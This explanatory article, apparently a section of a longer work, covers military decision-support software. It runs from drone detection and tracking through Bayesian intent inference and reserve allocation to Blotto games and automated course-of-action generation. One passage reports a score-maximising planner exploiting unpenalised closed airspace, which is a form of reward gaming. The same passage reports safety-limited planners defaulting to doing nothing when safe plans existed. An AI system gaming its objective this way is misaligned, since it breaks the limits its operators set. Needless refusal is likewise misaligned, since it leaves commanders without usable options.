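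Artificial training images can recover part of the loss. Eker and colleagues turned colour photographs of the new scenes into imitation infrared images, which raised the two low scores from 50.8 to 60.1 and from 25.6 to 38.4. Real infrared images of the same scenes raised them to 67.5 and 52.3. A force that has just arrived in a region has few such images, so its detectors are likely to be at their worst in the first weeks. It may also struggle to learn why they fail. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing aerial test collections mix up possible causes, such as place and time, so researchers can't separate their effects.

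### Following a vehicle from frame to frame

A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into tracks, each with its own identity number. It uses each vehicle's earlier movement to predict where the vehicle should appear next, then compares that prediction with the new boxes based on position, overlap and sometimes the vehicle's appearance. Each track shows a vehicle's path over time, from which analysts can read its speed and direction.

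Tracking is weakest when a vehicle goes out of sight for a while. Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*, compared six trackers on 20 drone videos of traffic and counted between 139 and 941 identity switches per tracker. Their own tracker, which made 172, drops a track after 30 frames without a match, or one second at 30 frames per second. In one example, a vehicle received a new ID number when it reappeared after 50 frames out of sight.

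They also examined two videos, each showing three vehicles passing under a bridge. In the second, three of the six trackers gave all three vehicles new identity numbers, so anyone counting identities would have reported six vehicles. The new tracker kept all the original numbers in both videos, although six vehicles are too few to show how reliable it would be elsewhere.

### Merging reports from several sensors

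The next step combines tracks from several aircraft with other information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list imagery, intelligence reports, military chat and social media among the possible inputs. The program first has to match reports that describe the same object. The map shows one convoy as two if the program misses a match, or two convoys as one if it matches their reports by mistake.

Once the program has matched the reports, it can combine their measurements. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example in which two estimates each have a variance (a measure of uncertainty) of 1. If their errors are independent, combining them lowers the variance to 0.5. If both estimates contain exactly the same error, the second adds nothing and the variance should stay at 1. At the river, a program that wrongly assumed independence would draw too small a circle around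 the trucks' likely position, and the next aircraft might search too little ground.

Sources can share errors without anyone noticing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, mentions sensors that rely on the same map and reports that already contain data from another report. *State Estimation* (2026) describes how the problem grows when two stations keep exchanging estimates. If both start with the same sighting of the trucks and treat every message as new evidence, the first message gives the receiving station the weight of two sightings. Its reply gives the first station three, and the next two messages raise the count to five and then eight, although nobody has looked at the trucks again.

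One remedy is covariance intersection, which combines estimates without assuming that they are independent. In the example with two equal variances, it leaves the variance at 1. However, when the reports really are independent, the combined estimate is less precise than it could be. Stations can instead send only their new measurements, or record where each report came from so that the program can recognize a repeat.

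### Counting units

Counting turns the merged tracks into a number of vehicles, from which analysts infer the type and size of the unit. *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, points out that tracking errors become counting errors, and that a total can look right because a double count has made up for a miss. Suppose 20 trucks drive through woods behind North. The detector finds only 14, but six of those get new track numbers when they come out from under the trees and are counted twice, so the total is 20. The next day the same trucks cross open ground. The detector again finds only 14, but this time the tracker makes no mistakes, so the total is 14. An analyst might wrongly conclude that six trucks had left.

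Dividing the 14 by a recall of 70% would restore the correct figure, but only if 70% is the right recall for those woods in that weather. A moving camera makes the count even less reliable. *Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (2026) finds that when methods count the people in the first frame and then add newcomers in each later frame, errors accumulate and significantly reduce accuracy.

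Even a correct vehicle count can fit more than one estimate of the enemy force. Twenty trucks might be one unit at full strength or parts of two weakened ones, and these would have different uses in an attack.

### Inferring intention with Bayes' rule

Before any report comes in, the commander at the river has no reason to favour one crossing, so each has a probability of 1/3 of being the place of attack. Suppose a sign of build-up appears at North with probability 0.8 if the attack is coming there, and with probability 0.2 if it is not. The 0.2 covers feints, decoys, detection errors and trucks on other business. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack at North after one such report:

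P(North | sign) = (0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 2/3

The numerator is the probability that the attack is coming at North and the sign appears. The denominator adds the probability that the attack is coming elsewhere and the sign still appears. Centre and South split the remaining third equally, so each falls to 1/6.

If a second, independent report also shows a build-up at North, the calculation starts from 2/3 instead of 1/3:

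P(North | two signs) = (0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3) = 8/9

The two reports must be independent, meaning that a misleading first report doesn't make the second more likely to mislead. They aren't independent if both aircraft filmed the same decoy. The second report was then bound to agree with the first, so the right figure for a headquarters that doesn't know about the decoy is still 2/3. If the headquarters discovers the decoy, it has to throw out both reports. The figure for North might even fall below 1/3 if the enemy tends to put decoys where it doesn't mean to attack.

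Real cases often lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second report merely repeats the source of the first, and a 50% chance that it is independent. The second sign then has a probability of 0.9 if the attack is coming at North and 0.6 if it is not, which puts the probability of an attack at North at 3/4. That is closer to the 2/3 for a repeated report than to the 8/9 for an independent one. A program that sends reserve units where an attack seems most likely would favour North too strongly if it used 8/9.

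The rule also divides probability only among the listed possibilities. An attack at two crossings at once, or at a ford nobody considered, starts with a probability of zero and stays there whatever the drones film.

### Many looks with the same error

An aircraft that loiters for 14 hours and supplies one image a minute provides 840 images of North, but the same error can recur in many of them. Ten images of what appear to be the same trucks could all show the same decoy, or the detector could mistake the same piece of farm machinery for a truck every time. If those ten images were treated as independent, the figures above would give odds of more than 500,000 to one in favor of an attack at North.

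In *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023) studied overconfidence in software that labels objects in indoor scenes by combining images from many viewpoints. If a model gives one label a probability of 51% in each of 50 nearby views, multiplying the probabilities as though the views were independent produces 88% confidence. Averaging them gives 51%. They also warn that a camera that lingers over one area can make the result there overconfident.

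Correcting the scores for individual images hardly improved the combined map. For one model, it reduced the calibration error in the images from 0.124 to 0.114, but the error in the map only from 0.451 to 0.450. A vendor who shows that a detector is well calibrated on individual images has therefore shown little about an estimate that combines thousands of them.

Another look still helps if it could give a different result. A view from another angle might reveal that a truck has no engine. Several hours of video might show that nobody refuels or moves the vehicles, which a single image could not. A radio intercept would have different weaknesses from a camera, although an enemy who builds a false camp may also send false messages from it.

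### Uneven watching and empty screens

Places that aircraft watch for longer will seem busier. Suppose 12 trucks pass each crossing every day, spread evenly over 24 hours. If aircraft watch North all day but Centre and South for only six hours each, a perfect detector will record 12 trucks at North and three at each of the others. Dividing by the hours of watching gives the same rate, half a truck an hour, at all three. A headquarters can't correct for this from the sightings alone. It also needs to know how long aircraft watched each place and how well the detector worked there, since trucks are easier to find on an open road than in woods.

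The distortion can reinforce itself if aircraft are sent where there are more sightings. The 12 trucks at North would then lead to another flight there, which would record more trucks. The staff could break this cycle by reserving some flying time for places with few sightings.

An empty screen can mislead in the opposite direction, because poor visibility can make it much weaker evidence that no attack is coming. With the original figures, seeing no sign of build-up at North lowers the probability of an attack there from 1/3 to 1/9. If fog halves the chance of noticing a sign, whether genuine or misleading, seeing none lowers the probability only to 1/4. A sign seen in the same fog would still raise it to 2/3, as before.

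Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* that most detectors attach a confidence score to each box but give no probability that the area outside the boxes is empty. They built a model that does, and report that it was well calibrated in tests that included drone images. Without that probability, a commander looking at a blank area of the map can't tell whether an aircraft searched it in clear weather, searched it in fog or never went there.

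### Decoys and concealment

Concealment lowers recall, so the estimate misses real vehicles, and decoys add false ones. The tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that an enemy would have to fool several kinds of sensor to succeed reliably, because paint that matches the colour of grass may still reflect near-infrared light differently. Polarization can also help to distinguish metal vehicles from plastic ones. But each extra camera adds weight to the aircraft and uses some of its power.

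Decoys can help the enemy even when no particular one fools anybody. Suppose the enemy puts out so many that the probability of a sign at North, when no attack is coming there, rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A sign at North now raises the probability of attack from 33% to only 44%, instead of 67%. The enemy has made its real build-up less noticeable without hiding any of it. If the software still uses 0.2, it will continue to produce 67%, so somebody has to update the 0.2 as the enemy's habits change.

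### How transparent is the battlefield?

Evidence from Ukraine partly supports the claim, made by many soldiers and analysts, that drones have made the battlefield transparent. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) cites Ukrainian estimates that drones caused more than 70% of battlefield losses on both sides in 2025. It also reports that many Western experts and officers share the Russian analyst Ruslan Pukhov's view of how drones have changed war. *Ukraine's intermediate range strike campaign and new mechanized attacks*, from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes a zone within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front where drones endanger any person or vehicle and both armies have had to spread out their forces. The institute calls this battlefield only "partially transparent".

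The loss figures can't show how transparent the battlefield is. They cover people and vehicles that drones found and hit, but recall, the share of all those present that drones found, also depends on how many they missed.

The best-known counterexample is Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (2024), from the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), attributes the surprise to secrecy and careful reconnaissance. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, planned the operation with only a few senior officers, probably face to face to avoid interception. Soldiers told reporters they learned of it only hours beforehand.

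Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces experimenting with innovative techniques in Kursk region* quotes an Institute for the Study of War assessment that Russian forces probably knew of several places where Ukraine could cross the border. Ukraine kept the advantage because its intentions and capabilities remained unclear. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly objects to the word "transparent" because seeing more does not mean understanding what is seen.

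Bayes' rule shows how an army can see a build-up and still be surprised. If a headquarters gives an attack in some sector a 1% chance, the sign that raised the probability of North from 1/3 to 2/3 would raise that 1% to only about 4%, and the staff might reasonably leave the reserve where it is.

Drones have become a greater danger near the front since the Kursk incursion more than two years ago. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) reports that cheap attack drones have cleared the area near the front of massed infantry. Surprise on the scale of Kursk may therefore be harder to achieve today, at least where drones are already dense. During the incursion, Business Insider quoted the analyst Franz-Stefan Gady as saying that surprise was still possible, but he limited this claim to the tactical level.

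Later evidence of small-scale surprise comes from around the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian partial battlefield air interdiction enabled recent Russian advances in Pokrovsk* cites Ukrainian soldiers who said that cloud and rain limited their drone flights in October and November 2025. Russian troops used the opportunity to infiltrate positions in larger groups. The institute considers the weather a contributing but not decisive factor.

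Bad weather also affects many drones at once. If fog covers the whole river, empty screens from North, Centre and South have the same cause, and the commander shouldn't count them as three separate reports that nothing is coming.

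## Calculating where the forces should go

Given a probability of attack at each crossing, a program can calculate where to send the reserve. It needs a list of the units, the places they could go, the time each unit takes to reach each place, and any constraints, such as a bridge too weak for tanks. It also needs an objective, the quantity to maximize or minimize. Reconnaissance provides evidence for the probabilities, and data about friendly forces provides most of the other inputs, but a person has to choose the objective.

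### Four units and three crossings

Suppose the commander wants the highest chance of holding the river, the enemy will attack at only one crossing, and every unit can get anywhere in time. If the enemy attacks a crossing with x units in place, let the probability that they hold it be

h(x) = 1 − 0.5^x

This gives each unit an even chance of stopping the attack, independently of the others, so the crossing falls only if all of them fail. One unit holds the crossing with probability 0.5, two with 0.75, three with 0.875 and four with 0.938. Each extra unit raises the probability by half as much as the one before.

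The chance of holding the river is the average of these figures, weighted by the probability of an attack at each crossing. After one report of a build-up, that probability was 2/3 for North and 1/6 each for Centre and South. Two units at North and one at each of the others, written (2,1,1), give

2/3 × 0.75 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.667

There are only 15 ways to spread four identical units over three crossings, so a program could try them all. A quicker method is to place one unit at a time wherever it adds most. The first unit adds 0.333 at North and the second adds 0.167. After that, a third unit at North, a first at Centre and a first at South would each add 0.083. The program can pick any two of these, so (2,1,1) and (3,1,0) tie.

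| Units at North, Centre, South | Chance of holding if North is 2/3 | Chance of holding if North is 8/9 | Chance of holding at the weakest crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.667 | 0.806 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.625 | 0.708 | 0 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0.833 | 0 |

The 8/9 column shows what the program calculates if it counts two pictures of the same decoy as independent reports. It then recommends (4,0,0) and displays a 0.833 chance of success, when the real chance is 0.625. The average loss compared with (2,1,1) is only 0.042, but one time in three the attack comes at Centre or South, where (4,0,0) places no forces.

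The recommendation also changes in jumps. While the probability for North is between 1/3 and 2/3, the best allocation is (2,1,1). Between 2/3 and 4/5 it is (3,1,0) or its mirror image (3,0,1), and above 4/5 it is (4,0,0). An estimate that rises from 0.79 to 0.81 can therefore move the last unit from Centre to North, although the commander has learned almost nothing. A headquarters that sees only the recommended allocation can't tell whether the estimate is close to one of these boundaries.

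The 0.5 in the formula matters as much as the enemy estimate. With the estimate for North at 2/3, if the units are fresh and well supplied and each fails with probability 0.3, the single best answer is (2,1,1). If they are tired and short of ammunition and each fails with probability 0.7, the best answer is (4,0,0). Strong units can spread out because one or two are usually enough, while weak ones have to mass. The same video of enemy trucks can therefore lead the program to recommend either spreading out or massing, depending on its data about the commander's own troops.

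### Choosing the objective

The calculation so far treats the loss of any crossing as equally bad. Suppose a town lies behind South, and the commander judges that losing South would be three times as bad as losing either of the other crossings. The enemy estimate is still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but each unit at South now counts three times as much. The first unit there adds 0.25 and the second adds 0.125. The best allocation becomes (2,0,2), and Centre loses its only unit because of the commander's judgement about the town.

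A staff officer who types "3" into a settings screen has made that judgement, whether or not the commander knows about it. The commander's intent is the natural source for such a number, but it is stated in words, and someone has to convert those words into weights.

The objective used here also gives the program no reason to hold a unit back. A fourth unit always adds some value, so the program always commits it. If the commander wants a reserve for the next day, the objective has to include its value, or a constraint has to keep the program from placing all four units.

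### An enemy who responds

The calculations so far assume that the probability of attack at each crossing stays the same whatever the commander does. But an enemy with its own drones can see four units arrive at North and attack at Centre instead. Against an attacker who sees the allocation and picks the weakest crossing, (2,1,1) gives a 0.5 chance of holding and (4,0,0) gives none. The possibility of such an attacker is also a reason to prefer (2,1,1) to (3,1,0), which leaves South open. A program that reports only the average chance of holding would miss this difference, because both allocations score 0.667.

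If the attacker can't see the allocation, the commander can do better by drawing lots for which crossing gets the second unit. Any crossing then has a one-in-three chance of two units and a two-in-three chance of one:

1/3 × 0.75 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.583

No other method guarantees a higher chance of holding, because the enemy can also choose at random. If the enemy is equally likely to attack each crossing, even the best allocation holds only 58.3% of the time.

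Drawing lots provides this guarantee but ignores the evidence about North. It does 0.083 worse than a fixed (2,1,1) if the 2/3 estimate is right, and 0.083 better if the enemy anticipates the fixed plan and avoids North. On these figures, drawing lots is better only if the enemy is more likely than not to have worked out the fixed plan. It also stops helping once enemy drones spot which road the second unit is on.

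Game theorists study this kind of problem as the Colonel Blotto game. The French mathematician Émile Borel described it in a 1921 paper, which the Econometric Society (1953) published in English as *The Theory of Play and Integral Equations with Skew Symmetric Kernels*. *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a RAND Corporation memorandum, describes it in military terms. Blotto and an enemy each divide a force among several hills of different value, without knowing the other's split, and attack all the hills at the same moment. Whoever sends more to a hill wins its value.

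Gross and Wagner found a geometric solution for three hills and two equal forces. If one hill is worth at least as much as the other two together, Blotto sends everything there. Otherwise, he draws a triangle with sides proportional to the hills' values and draws the largest circle that fits inside it. He places a hemisphere on the circle, picks a random point on its curved surface, and drops straight down to the triangle. Lines from the landing point to the corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, and he divides his force in proportion to their areas. With three equal hills, each gets a share that is equally likely to be anything from zero to two-thirds. The enemy then has no split that wins on average.

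Allocations are harder to calculate when the forces are unequal. In *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) describe the solution for cases where no single battlefield is too valuable. For example, if no battlefield is worth more than a quarter of the total value, a force half the size of its opponent leaves each battlefield empty half the time and matches the opponent's range of commitments the other half. It wins a quarter of the total value on average. Bichler and Ghosh also give the first efficient method of approximating a solution for any force sizes and battlefield values, provided the two players agree on the values. This problem had been open for more than a century.

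They warn against simplifying the game by allowing only certain round amounts of force and then solving it exactly. In their example with two battlefields, an opponent who isn't restricted to those amounts can gain 1/12 of the total value, however small the steps between them are. But reserve units come in whole numbers, so the river is closer to the version with indivisible forces. According to *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024), nobody has found a general description of the solutions to that version, although programs can compute them for particular cases.

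Blotto also simplifies combat by assuming that the larger force always wins a hill, when in practice two units at North can still lose to a weaker attack. It adds up the hills, so a success in one place can make up for a disaster in another. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) analyses both that scoring rule and one that scores a player only on the worst battlefield. The second rule suits a river defence better if one enemy bridgehead is enough to lose the whole line.

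### What another look is worth

If the commander knew for certain where the attack was coming, all four units could go there and would hold with probability 0.938. Without that knowledge, the best achievable probability is 0.667. Further reconnaissance could therefore add at most 0.271.

A real second look adds much less. Suppose another aircraft checks North, with the same reliability as the first and independently of it. There is a 60% chance that it reports a build-up, which raises North to 8/9. The commander then rightly chooses (4,0,0) and holds with probability 0.833. There is a 40% chance that it reports nothing, which takes North back to 1/3. The best choice is then (2,1,1), which holds with probability 0.583. The average before the flight is

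0.6 × 0.833 + 0.4 × 0.583 = 0.733

so the look is worth 0.067, about a quarter of the value of certainty. It is worth that only because the answer could change the allocation. If the commander were going to choose (2,1,1) regardless, the same flight would be worth nothing for this decision.

If the second look only repeats the first and the program counts it as new, the flight causes a loss of 0.042 instead, because of the mistaken switch to (4,0,0).

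Waiting for the second report also takes time that the units could spend moving. Suppose the commander holds back all four units until it arrives, and that they defend nothing if they arrive late. With a perfect report, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of arriving late is below 29%. With the realistic report, that chance must be below 9%. Unless the units are close or the enemy is slow, the information loses nearly all its value.

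Keeping one unit back is often a better compromise. One unit could go to each crossing while the fourth waits on the road behind Centre and joins whichever unit is attacked. If the fourth always arrives in time, the defence holds with probability 0.75 wherever the enemy comes, which beats (2,1,1) and doesn't depend on the estimate for North. If it never arrives in time, the probability is 0.5. Keeping it back is the better choice when its chance of arriving in time is above two in three. To compare these options, a program needs travel times that account for the state of the road and the danger on it, because distance on a map is a poor guide to whether the unit will get there.

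### Moving and changing the order

A unit cannot defend a crossing while it is on the road. It also burns fuel, some of its vehicles may break down, and near the front it is exposed to drones that attack moving vehicles. The calculation at the river left all this out by assuming that every unit was free to go anywhere.

A unit sent the wrong way takes longer to redirect than one still in reserve, because it has to drive back first. Suppose the reserve is 40 minutes from South. A unit sets out for North, drives for half an hour and is then ordered to South. It needs half an hour to get back and another 40 minutes to reach South, so it arrives 70 minutes after the second order, rather than the 40 it would have taken from reserve. An enemy who can trigger the first order with a few decoys gains that extra half-hour.

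Software that recalculates whenever new data arrives makes such reversals more likely. If the estimate for North keeps crossing 4/5, the recommendation switches between (3,1,0) and (4,0,0), and one unit is sent back and forth between Centre and North. A penalty for each move fixes this. If moving a unit counts as a loss of 0.02 in the chance of holding, the program sends Centre's unit to North only when the estimate rises above 0.86, and sends it back only when the estimate falls below 0.74. Somebody has to choose the penalty as well, and it should be larger when the roads are dangerous. Game theorists have made similar changes to Blotto. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* mentions a 2010 version by Roberson and Kvasov in which each unit of force a player uses lowers that player's payoff.

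Penalising moves doesn't account for an enemy who is moving too. *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (Guan, Shishika and colleagues, 2023) adds movement to Blotto. Places are points on a network, and each turn forces can move only to a neighbouring point. The defender moves first, the attacker sees the result and then moves, and the defender loses as soon as the attacker has more force at any key point.

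In their small example, the defender has six robots and the attacker has two. The defender starts with two robots at each of three points and would stay safe by leaving them there, since the attacker can never bring more than two to one point. Instead, the defender moves one robot, leaving three at the first point, two at the second and one at the third. The attacker, who has one robot at each of the last two points, moves both to the third and wins, despite being outnumbered three to one overall.

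For any network, Guan and colleagues can calculate the smallest ratio of defending to attacking force that guarantees a successful defence, and the moves that achieve it. They also proved that the attacker gains nothing by splitting its force. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the attacker sees everything and always moves second, so it may require more force than a commander has. It also assumes that the defender knows exactly where the attackers are. *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information* (2022) applies similar rules to a defender who guards a fixed route, such as the supply road behind the river, and must commit forces before learning where the attacker will go.

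### Larger problems

The one-unit-at-a-time method works at the river because the units are identical and each adds less than the last. It can fail badly when the units differ. Suppose attacks at North and Centre are equally likely. Unit A holds North with probability 0.9 and Centre with 0.8, while unit B holds North with 0.8 but Centre with only 0.1, perhaps because its weapons can't stop the tanks there. The method places the best match first, so it sends A to North and then B to Centre, which gives an overall chance of holding of 0.5, compared with 0.8 if the two units are swapped.

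This is an assignment problem. Each unit has a different value in each place, and the program looks for the best combination. If each place takes exactly one unit and the values simply add up, standard methods find the best answer quickly, even for thousands of units. Those methods don't apply when several units can share a place and each one's contribution depends on which others are there. Checking every allocation is also impractical, since 20 different units and ten places allow 10^20 of them.

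The most studied problem of this type concerns weapons and targets, and its mathematics carries over to the river although its purpose is different. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, consider air defence, where launchers must be matched to incoming aircraft and missiles. The aim is to minimize the total value of what survives:

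Σ V_j × Π (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

V_j is the value of target j, p_ij is the probability that weapon i destroys it, and x_ij is 1 if the plan uses that weapon on that target and 0 otherwise. Π multiplies the survival chances together, and Σ adds up the results for all targets. If V_j is instead the probability of an attack at crossing j and every p_ij is 0.5, the formula gives the chance of losing the river.

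The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but large cases have become much easier to solve. Pytlak and colleagues report that solving the direct formulation takes at least several tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets. The best method they tested solved a problem of that size in about a tenth of a second on an ordinary desktop computer, and one twice as large in about half a second. Similar methods now handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets.

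The program is fast because it works with bundles. A bundle is a set of weapons for one target or, at the river, a set of units for one crossing. Twenty units form about a million possible bundles for every crossing, so the program starts with a few sensible ones and finds the best combination of those. It uses that solution to give each unit a value, based on how much the unit contributes where it is. It then looks for a new bundle that would be worth more than the combined value of its units. If it finds one, it adds the bundle and solves again; otherwise it stops. Further steps deal with answers that split a unit between two places.

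Planning over several stages is harder still, because the plan has to allow for every way the earlier stages might turn out. If each of N targets may or may not have survived, there are 2^N situations to prepare for, or about 10^30 for 100 targets. Pytlak and colleagues therefore use a shortcut from engineering called receding horizon control. The program plans all the remaining stages from the current situation, carries out only the first, observes what happened, and plans again. They call the result "shoot-look-shoot". At the river, this would mean moving two units, looking again, and then deciding about the others.

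The shortcut is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the best overall plan, and it depends on a fresh look at the situation between stages. If fog or jamming prevents that, the program replans from outdated information. Their standard formula also assumes that the defender fires everything available. They point out that nobody does this in practice when weapons greatly outnumber targets, because of the expense. This assumption is the same flaw that made the river program commit its last unit.

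### Limits a plan must not break

A constraint can protect against a bad estimate. If the commander forbids any empty crossing, only (2,1,1) and its two rearrangements remain, and the decoy can no longer cause the program to recommend (4,0,0). But if the estimate is right and North really is at 8/9, the rule lowers the chance of holding from 0.833 to 0.722.

That rule is easy to check before anybody moves. Others depend on what happens afterwards. No order can ensure that every unit arrives with a quarter of its fuel left, for example, because a blocked road may force a detour. The commander therefore has to say how often such limits may be broken, and *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) shows that even this instruction is ambiguous.

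They give the example of a planner who accepts breaking a limit in at most 5% of missions and faces two equally common situations. A cautious plan scores 0.8 in both. It never breaks a limit in the first situation but does so 10% of the time in the second. Standing down scores 0.3 and never breaks a limit. If the 5% cap applies to the average across both situations, the cautious plan is acceptable in both, but that average is of little use to a commander about to face the second. If the cap applies to each situation separately, the planner must stand down in the second, and the average score falls from 0.8 to 0.55.

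Bagci and colleagues then trained planning programs in a commercial wargame. The missions were air strikes, which involve targeting rather than placing reserves, but the planning problem is similar. For each mission, a program chose one of 8,640 plans, some of which meant standing down. At least 90% of the crewed aircraft had to survive, the survivors had to return with at least 15% of their fuel, and none could enter closed airspace. Each program trained on 8,000 simulated missions in five scenarios, three times over, and then planned 3,000 new missions.

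A program that learned only to maximize its score broke a limit in 44% of the test missions. Three-quarters of these breaches were entries into closed airspace. The score didn't penalize these entries, and routes through closed airspace scored slightly higher. Programs designed to keep the average breach rate below 5% mostly did well, but a low average sometimes masked a high rate in one scenario. One program broke a limit in 3.9% of its missions overall but in 19.5% of those in one scenario.

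The team's own method, HardNet-PPO, first estimates the risk of every plan and then allows only those that pass. It broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions, and in no more than 3% of missions in any scenario. One of the averaging methods did about as well when judged on its top recommendation, with 12 breaches. But when the programs picked from their whole range of plans, breaches rose to 174 for the averaging method and only 19 for HardNet-PPO. This matters for any tool that offers a commander several options, because the second and third may be much riskier than the first.

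In two scenarios, the programs with safety limits usually recommended doing nothing even though a safe and effective plan existed. A program that avoids risk during training may never try a plan often enough to learn that it is safe. It takes 59 trials without a breach to show with 95% confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time. In one case HardNet-PPO approved a plan that broke no limits in 200 missions but destroyed no targets. The programs also tended to return the same plan for every version of a scenario, even though the defences had moved. A recommendation to do nothing can therefore mean either that no good plan exists or that the program hasn't found one, and the commander would need to know which. These results all come from one simulator, and no planning staff have tried the system.

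### Missing data about one's own units

All these methods assume that the list of units is correct. Suppose a program recommends (2,1,1), but one of the two units bound for North is wrongly listed as having fuel. The real allocation is then (1,1,1), which holds with probability 0.5. With the right information, the program would have recommended the best allocation of three units, such as (2,1,0), which holds with probability 0.583. The wrong entry lowers the probability by 0.083, twice as much as a poor method would by recommending (2,2,0) instead of (2,1,1).

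The air-tasking study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggests that real headquarters are in much the same position. In the 72-hour cycle for planning US air missions, dividing aircraft among them takes an estimated 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce the plan in minutes, with perhaps a few hours for people to review and adjust it. Software would also make late changes easier. Today, adding a mission after the target list closes means taking aircraft from another mission, which then needs replacements from elsewhere, and there are soon too many changes for people to work through in time.

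They base this optimism on companies such as FedEx, UPS and Amazon, which already match vehicles to deliveries on a huge scale and replan as new packages come in. The comparison has limits, some of which they acknowledge. UPS doesn't drive off-road or under fire, and it knows the address on every package, whereas the commander at the river has to guess where the reserve will be needed. The system they propose doesn't exist yet, so the time savings are forecasts. The 12-to-18-hour estimate relies on a 2005 study by Air Force officers.

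The Air Force lacks the single, current record of vehicles, stocks and staff that the delivery companies have. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco illustrate the gap with a mission that needs four missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two missiles, and two available pilots. But pilots need a specific qualification for that missile, and the squadron keeps the record of who has it. Unless somebody phones the squadron to ask, the software can't determine whether its plan is possible.

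Planners can't know exactly what will be available on the day, so squadrons commonly promise a set number of flights with a general-purpose load, and planners fit the missions to those. This is reasonable, but it means that a better algorithm would still choose among standard packages instead of the force's real capabilities.

The people who hold the data are often reluctant to share it because they worry that others will misread it, miss its limitations or find mistakes in it. The Pentagon identified the problem in a major defence review 20 years ago and has issued several directives since. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find that it has made significant progress in sharing intelligence and the locations of friendly units, but relatively little in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks and drivers, spare parts or pilots' qualifications.

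## Software that writes courses of action, and how it has scored

An allocation such as "two, one, one" specifies which reserve units go to which crossing. A full course of action also specifies which road each unit takes, when it leaves, who supports it and what it does if the enemy gets there first. Programs produce such plans in two main ways. Some simulate many variants and keep those with the best results. Others use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to draft plans from orders, maps and data.

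### Simulating many variants

DARPA tried the first method in the late 2000s with a programme called Deep Green. A commander would come up with the basic plan and sketch it on a digital map, and software would turn the sketch into units, routes and timings. A fast simulator would then play the plan against possible enemy plans, branching wherever events could go more than one way. Once the operation began, another program would compare incoming reports with those branches, estimate which one the battle was following and warn the commander of upcoming decisions.

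Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency left that part to the program as well in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025). In their scenario, 16 enemy platoons, 13 of armoured infantry and three of tanks, advance across Rådmansö in Sweden. The defender has between one and 16 platoons and must decide where to put them. The roads run through 14 areas where a fight could take place, which the study calls boxes. The program's inputs are the boxes, the road distances between them, the type and strength of every platoon, and the enemy's routes and travel times, which the team took from a simulation recorded in 2003.

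Ten different platoons could go into 14 boxes in 14^10 ways, or about 289 billion, so the program can't try them all. It starts with 256 placements spread evenly over the possibilities, then simulates and ranks them. It then builds new placements, mostly from the better ones. About 40% of the time, it takes one placement and moves a single platoon, usually to a nearby box. The rest of the time, it normally mixes two placements, choosing each platoon's box at random from one or the other. It simulates each new placement, adds it to the list and drops the worst. The search stops when 17 rounds in a row add nothing to the top 40. With ten platoons, this takes about 4,500 simulations.

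In each simulation, the platoons drive to their boxes and fight any enemy that arrives. Tables from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth give the losses, which depend on the ratio of the two sides' strength and on whether the defender had time to prepare. A force that falls to 30% of its strength drops out. After a victory, the program tries different next moves for the surviving defenders and continues with the best one. The program heavily penalizes a placement if a platoon runs into the enemy before reaching its box. Terrain and weather have no effect on the fighting.

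The program scores each result with this formula, in which lower is better:

score = enemy strength left + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

Each unit of enemy strength left at the end adds 1.1 to the score, because it counts both as strength that could break through and as losses the defender failed to inflict. Each unit of the defender's own losses adds only 0.2. The program would therefore give up five platoons to stop one enemy platoon of equal strength. That might suit a commander at the river who has to hold until relief arrives, whatever the losses, but it would be wrong for one who needs the reserve for an attack the next day.

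Seven platoons were enough to stop the 16. The best plan for seven put one infantry platoon forward to delay the enemy and five where the main fight would take place. A search with ten platoons averaged 456 seconds on 12 processor cores. A commander in a hurry could stop the search early and take the best plan found so far. This is safer with ten platoons than with seven because the search finds winning plans earlier.

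Schubert and colleagues' program groups plans that are similar in both layout and score, and shows the commander the best of each group. They chose this because a commander who sees only the top plan can only accept or reject it, and may end up ignoring the system. Showing the ten best plans doesn't help much either, as they may be nearly identical. With seven platoons there were 51 groups, and only two contained a winning plan, so the commander can also see that most other ways of using the seven platoons fail.

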